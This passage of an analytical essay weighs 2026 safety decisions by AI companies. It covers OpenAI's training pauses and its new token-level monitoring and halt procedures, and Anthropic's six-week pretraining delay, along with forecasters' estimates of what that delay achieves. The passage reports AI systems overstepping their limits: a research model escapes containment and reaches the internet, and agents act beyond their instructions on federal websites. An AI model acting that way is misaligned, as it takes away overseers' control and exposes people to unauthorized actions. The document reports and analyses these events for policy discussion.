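The government's worry had some basis, since an army has good reason to avoid software that a supplier can change during an operation. People who press the legitimacy objection may also not want a private company to set limits on an elected government. Someone could agree with Anthropic's two limits and still want Congress, rather than the company, to impose them.

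### OpenAI's pauses

On the day of the appeals court's ruling, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It had already slowed down once that summer, after one of its models escaped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

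The two technical reasons OpenAI gave were the incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reached that judgment on August 7 and immediately extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Before that summer, it had not monitored all the training runs in which models used tools.

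Detectors in the new monitoring system inspected the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step, and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring, which no law required, added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

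In August OpenAI was introducing network controls meant to prevent a single breach from letting a model reach the internet. But on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the filtering around its training environment and gained limited internet access. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the kill switch failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

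OpenAI says the pause began on September 20, the same day as the escape and five days before it disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision hours after the disclosure, which makes the pause look like a response to bad publicity. If OpenAI's date is right, the technical failure came first and the publicity cannot have caused the pause, though it may have affected how long the pause lasted and what OpenAI said about it.

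OpenAI's motives for its next decision are harder to separate. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that on September 28 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. This is a technical reason, but OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, where a recent act of caution would have been useful. The company was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan.

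OpenAI afterwards changed its procedures. The main change was to cut off internet access during frontier model training, according to Campbell's October article, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). By November a central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that work also stops automatically when the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In August, staff could have taken up to an hour to stop a run after the monitors detected something.

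No official ordered any of this, but OpenAI also decided by itself how much safety was enough. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and nobody outside the company had the authority to say that its confidence was premature. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use, an aspiration. After that year's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reports backed by a power to investigate.

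### Anthropic's delay and its modeled effect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that a company can reduce risk by setting an example, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The idea is that a careful company publishes its safety methods, other companies adopt them, and its good practices attract talented people whom its rivals also want. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

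The essay, published on November 30, also announced a decision that fits this theory. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to give it time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. By his account, the company made the decision alone, based on technical judgment.

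*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a model in which the delay at Anthropic postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each week of delay would therefore gain the world at most half a day.

The table compares this with estimates for other ways of slowing down. All the estimates come from the same group or from others using its model. They concern different milestones, so the comparison is rough.

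| Measure | Milestone | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days before doing so | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

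The estimates for waiting periods come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait achieves less than one might hope because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. This probably also explains part of the result for pretraining, since Anthropic's existing models and its competitors' researchers keep working in the meantime.

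In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the policy to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would then delay development by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

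The estimate of two to three days deserves some caution because the forecasters expect very fast progress, and the effect of delaying a model depends on how much that model would have sped up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies on an estimate by METR, which evaluates frontier models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also favor a pause in AI research and development, which gives them a reason to find small delays inadequate but does not make their arithmetic wrong.

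Counting days also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If six weeks of work prevent the theft of a dangerous model's weights, the benefit could be very large even if superintelligence arrives on the same date. A commenter on the announcement says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which a model of the pretraining delay alone would not capture. The estimate is good evidence that one company's delay gives other people little extra time, but weak evidence of how well the company used its own time.

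Amodei does not consider that example enough. His essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a pace for the whole frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei had already called for a slowdown in a September essay. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Neither expects technical work to succeed without a political decision, though they disagree about which one is needed.

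### How defenders and critics read the four decisions

Defenders can argue that without evaluations and safeguards, political decision-makers would have had nothing to adopt. OpenAI needed a test of hacking ability before it could decide that Astra required stricter controls. A law that requires audits is of little use if nobody knows how to audit a model. Three of Amodei's five elements consist of finding out what a model can do and how dangerous it is. The table shows what better technical work might have changed in each case.

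| Decision | Who made it | What better technical work might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Possibly a shorter withdrawal, or none |
| Supply-chain designation | Pentagon, upheld by an appeals court | Little, while the parties disagreed about who should have control |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Containment that worked would have made it unnecessary |
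| Delay in pretraining | Anthropic | Adequate security and alignment would have made it unnecessary |

Both companies lacked a method good enough to use. OpenAI wanted to cut its research models off from the internet but failed. When such a method is missing, an additional engineer may do more good than an additional campaigner, as in the reversed version of the earlier multiplication example.

Critics can answer that others set the terms within which the companies could act. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so competitors largely determine how cautious a company can be. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories but that agreement might be difficult. A joint pause would have required cooperation among companies whose backers were then financing opposite sides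 of an election. The largest delay in the forecasters' table is also the one that most needs outside enforcement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. Larsen and Dean expect even the resulting year to be insufficient unless governments use it to put a more durable policy in place.

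OpenAI concedes part of this argument. It says it will build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", but it also says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It would not need such approaches if it expected technical work to settle that question.

Taken literally, the dependence objection is false, because OpenAI reduced some risk without any political decision. If a critic calls the company's choice political because it exercised power over a dangerous technology, then every use of a safety method is political, and the objection no longer gives a reason to prefer political campaigning to technical research. A weaker version of the objection still holds, which is that without binding rules, technical results reduce risk only as far as the people in charge choose and their competitors allow.

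Four cases are enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but not to show how often it does. All four come from one country, one year and one administration that was unusually hostile to one of the two companies. Leaders of both companies also say they fear what they are building, and a company whose leaders had no such fear might have continued training after seeing the same evidence of an escape.

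These are also the decisions that became news. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a laboratory finds a dangerous behavior in testing and quietly removes it before release, or when it finds one and releases the model anyway. Missing the first kind of case makes technical work look less effective than it is, and missing the second makes it look more effective. Nobody can say which is more common without a record of what evaluators found in each frontier model, who received the results and what they did next. The government's review of new models may already be producing part of such a record, but the administration has not even published the review's rules.
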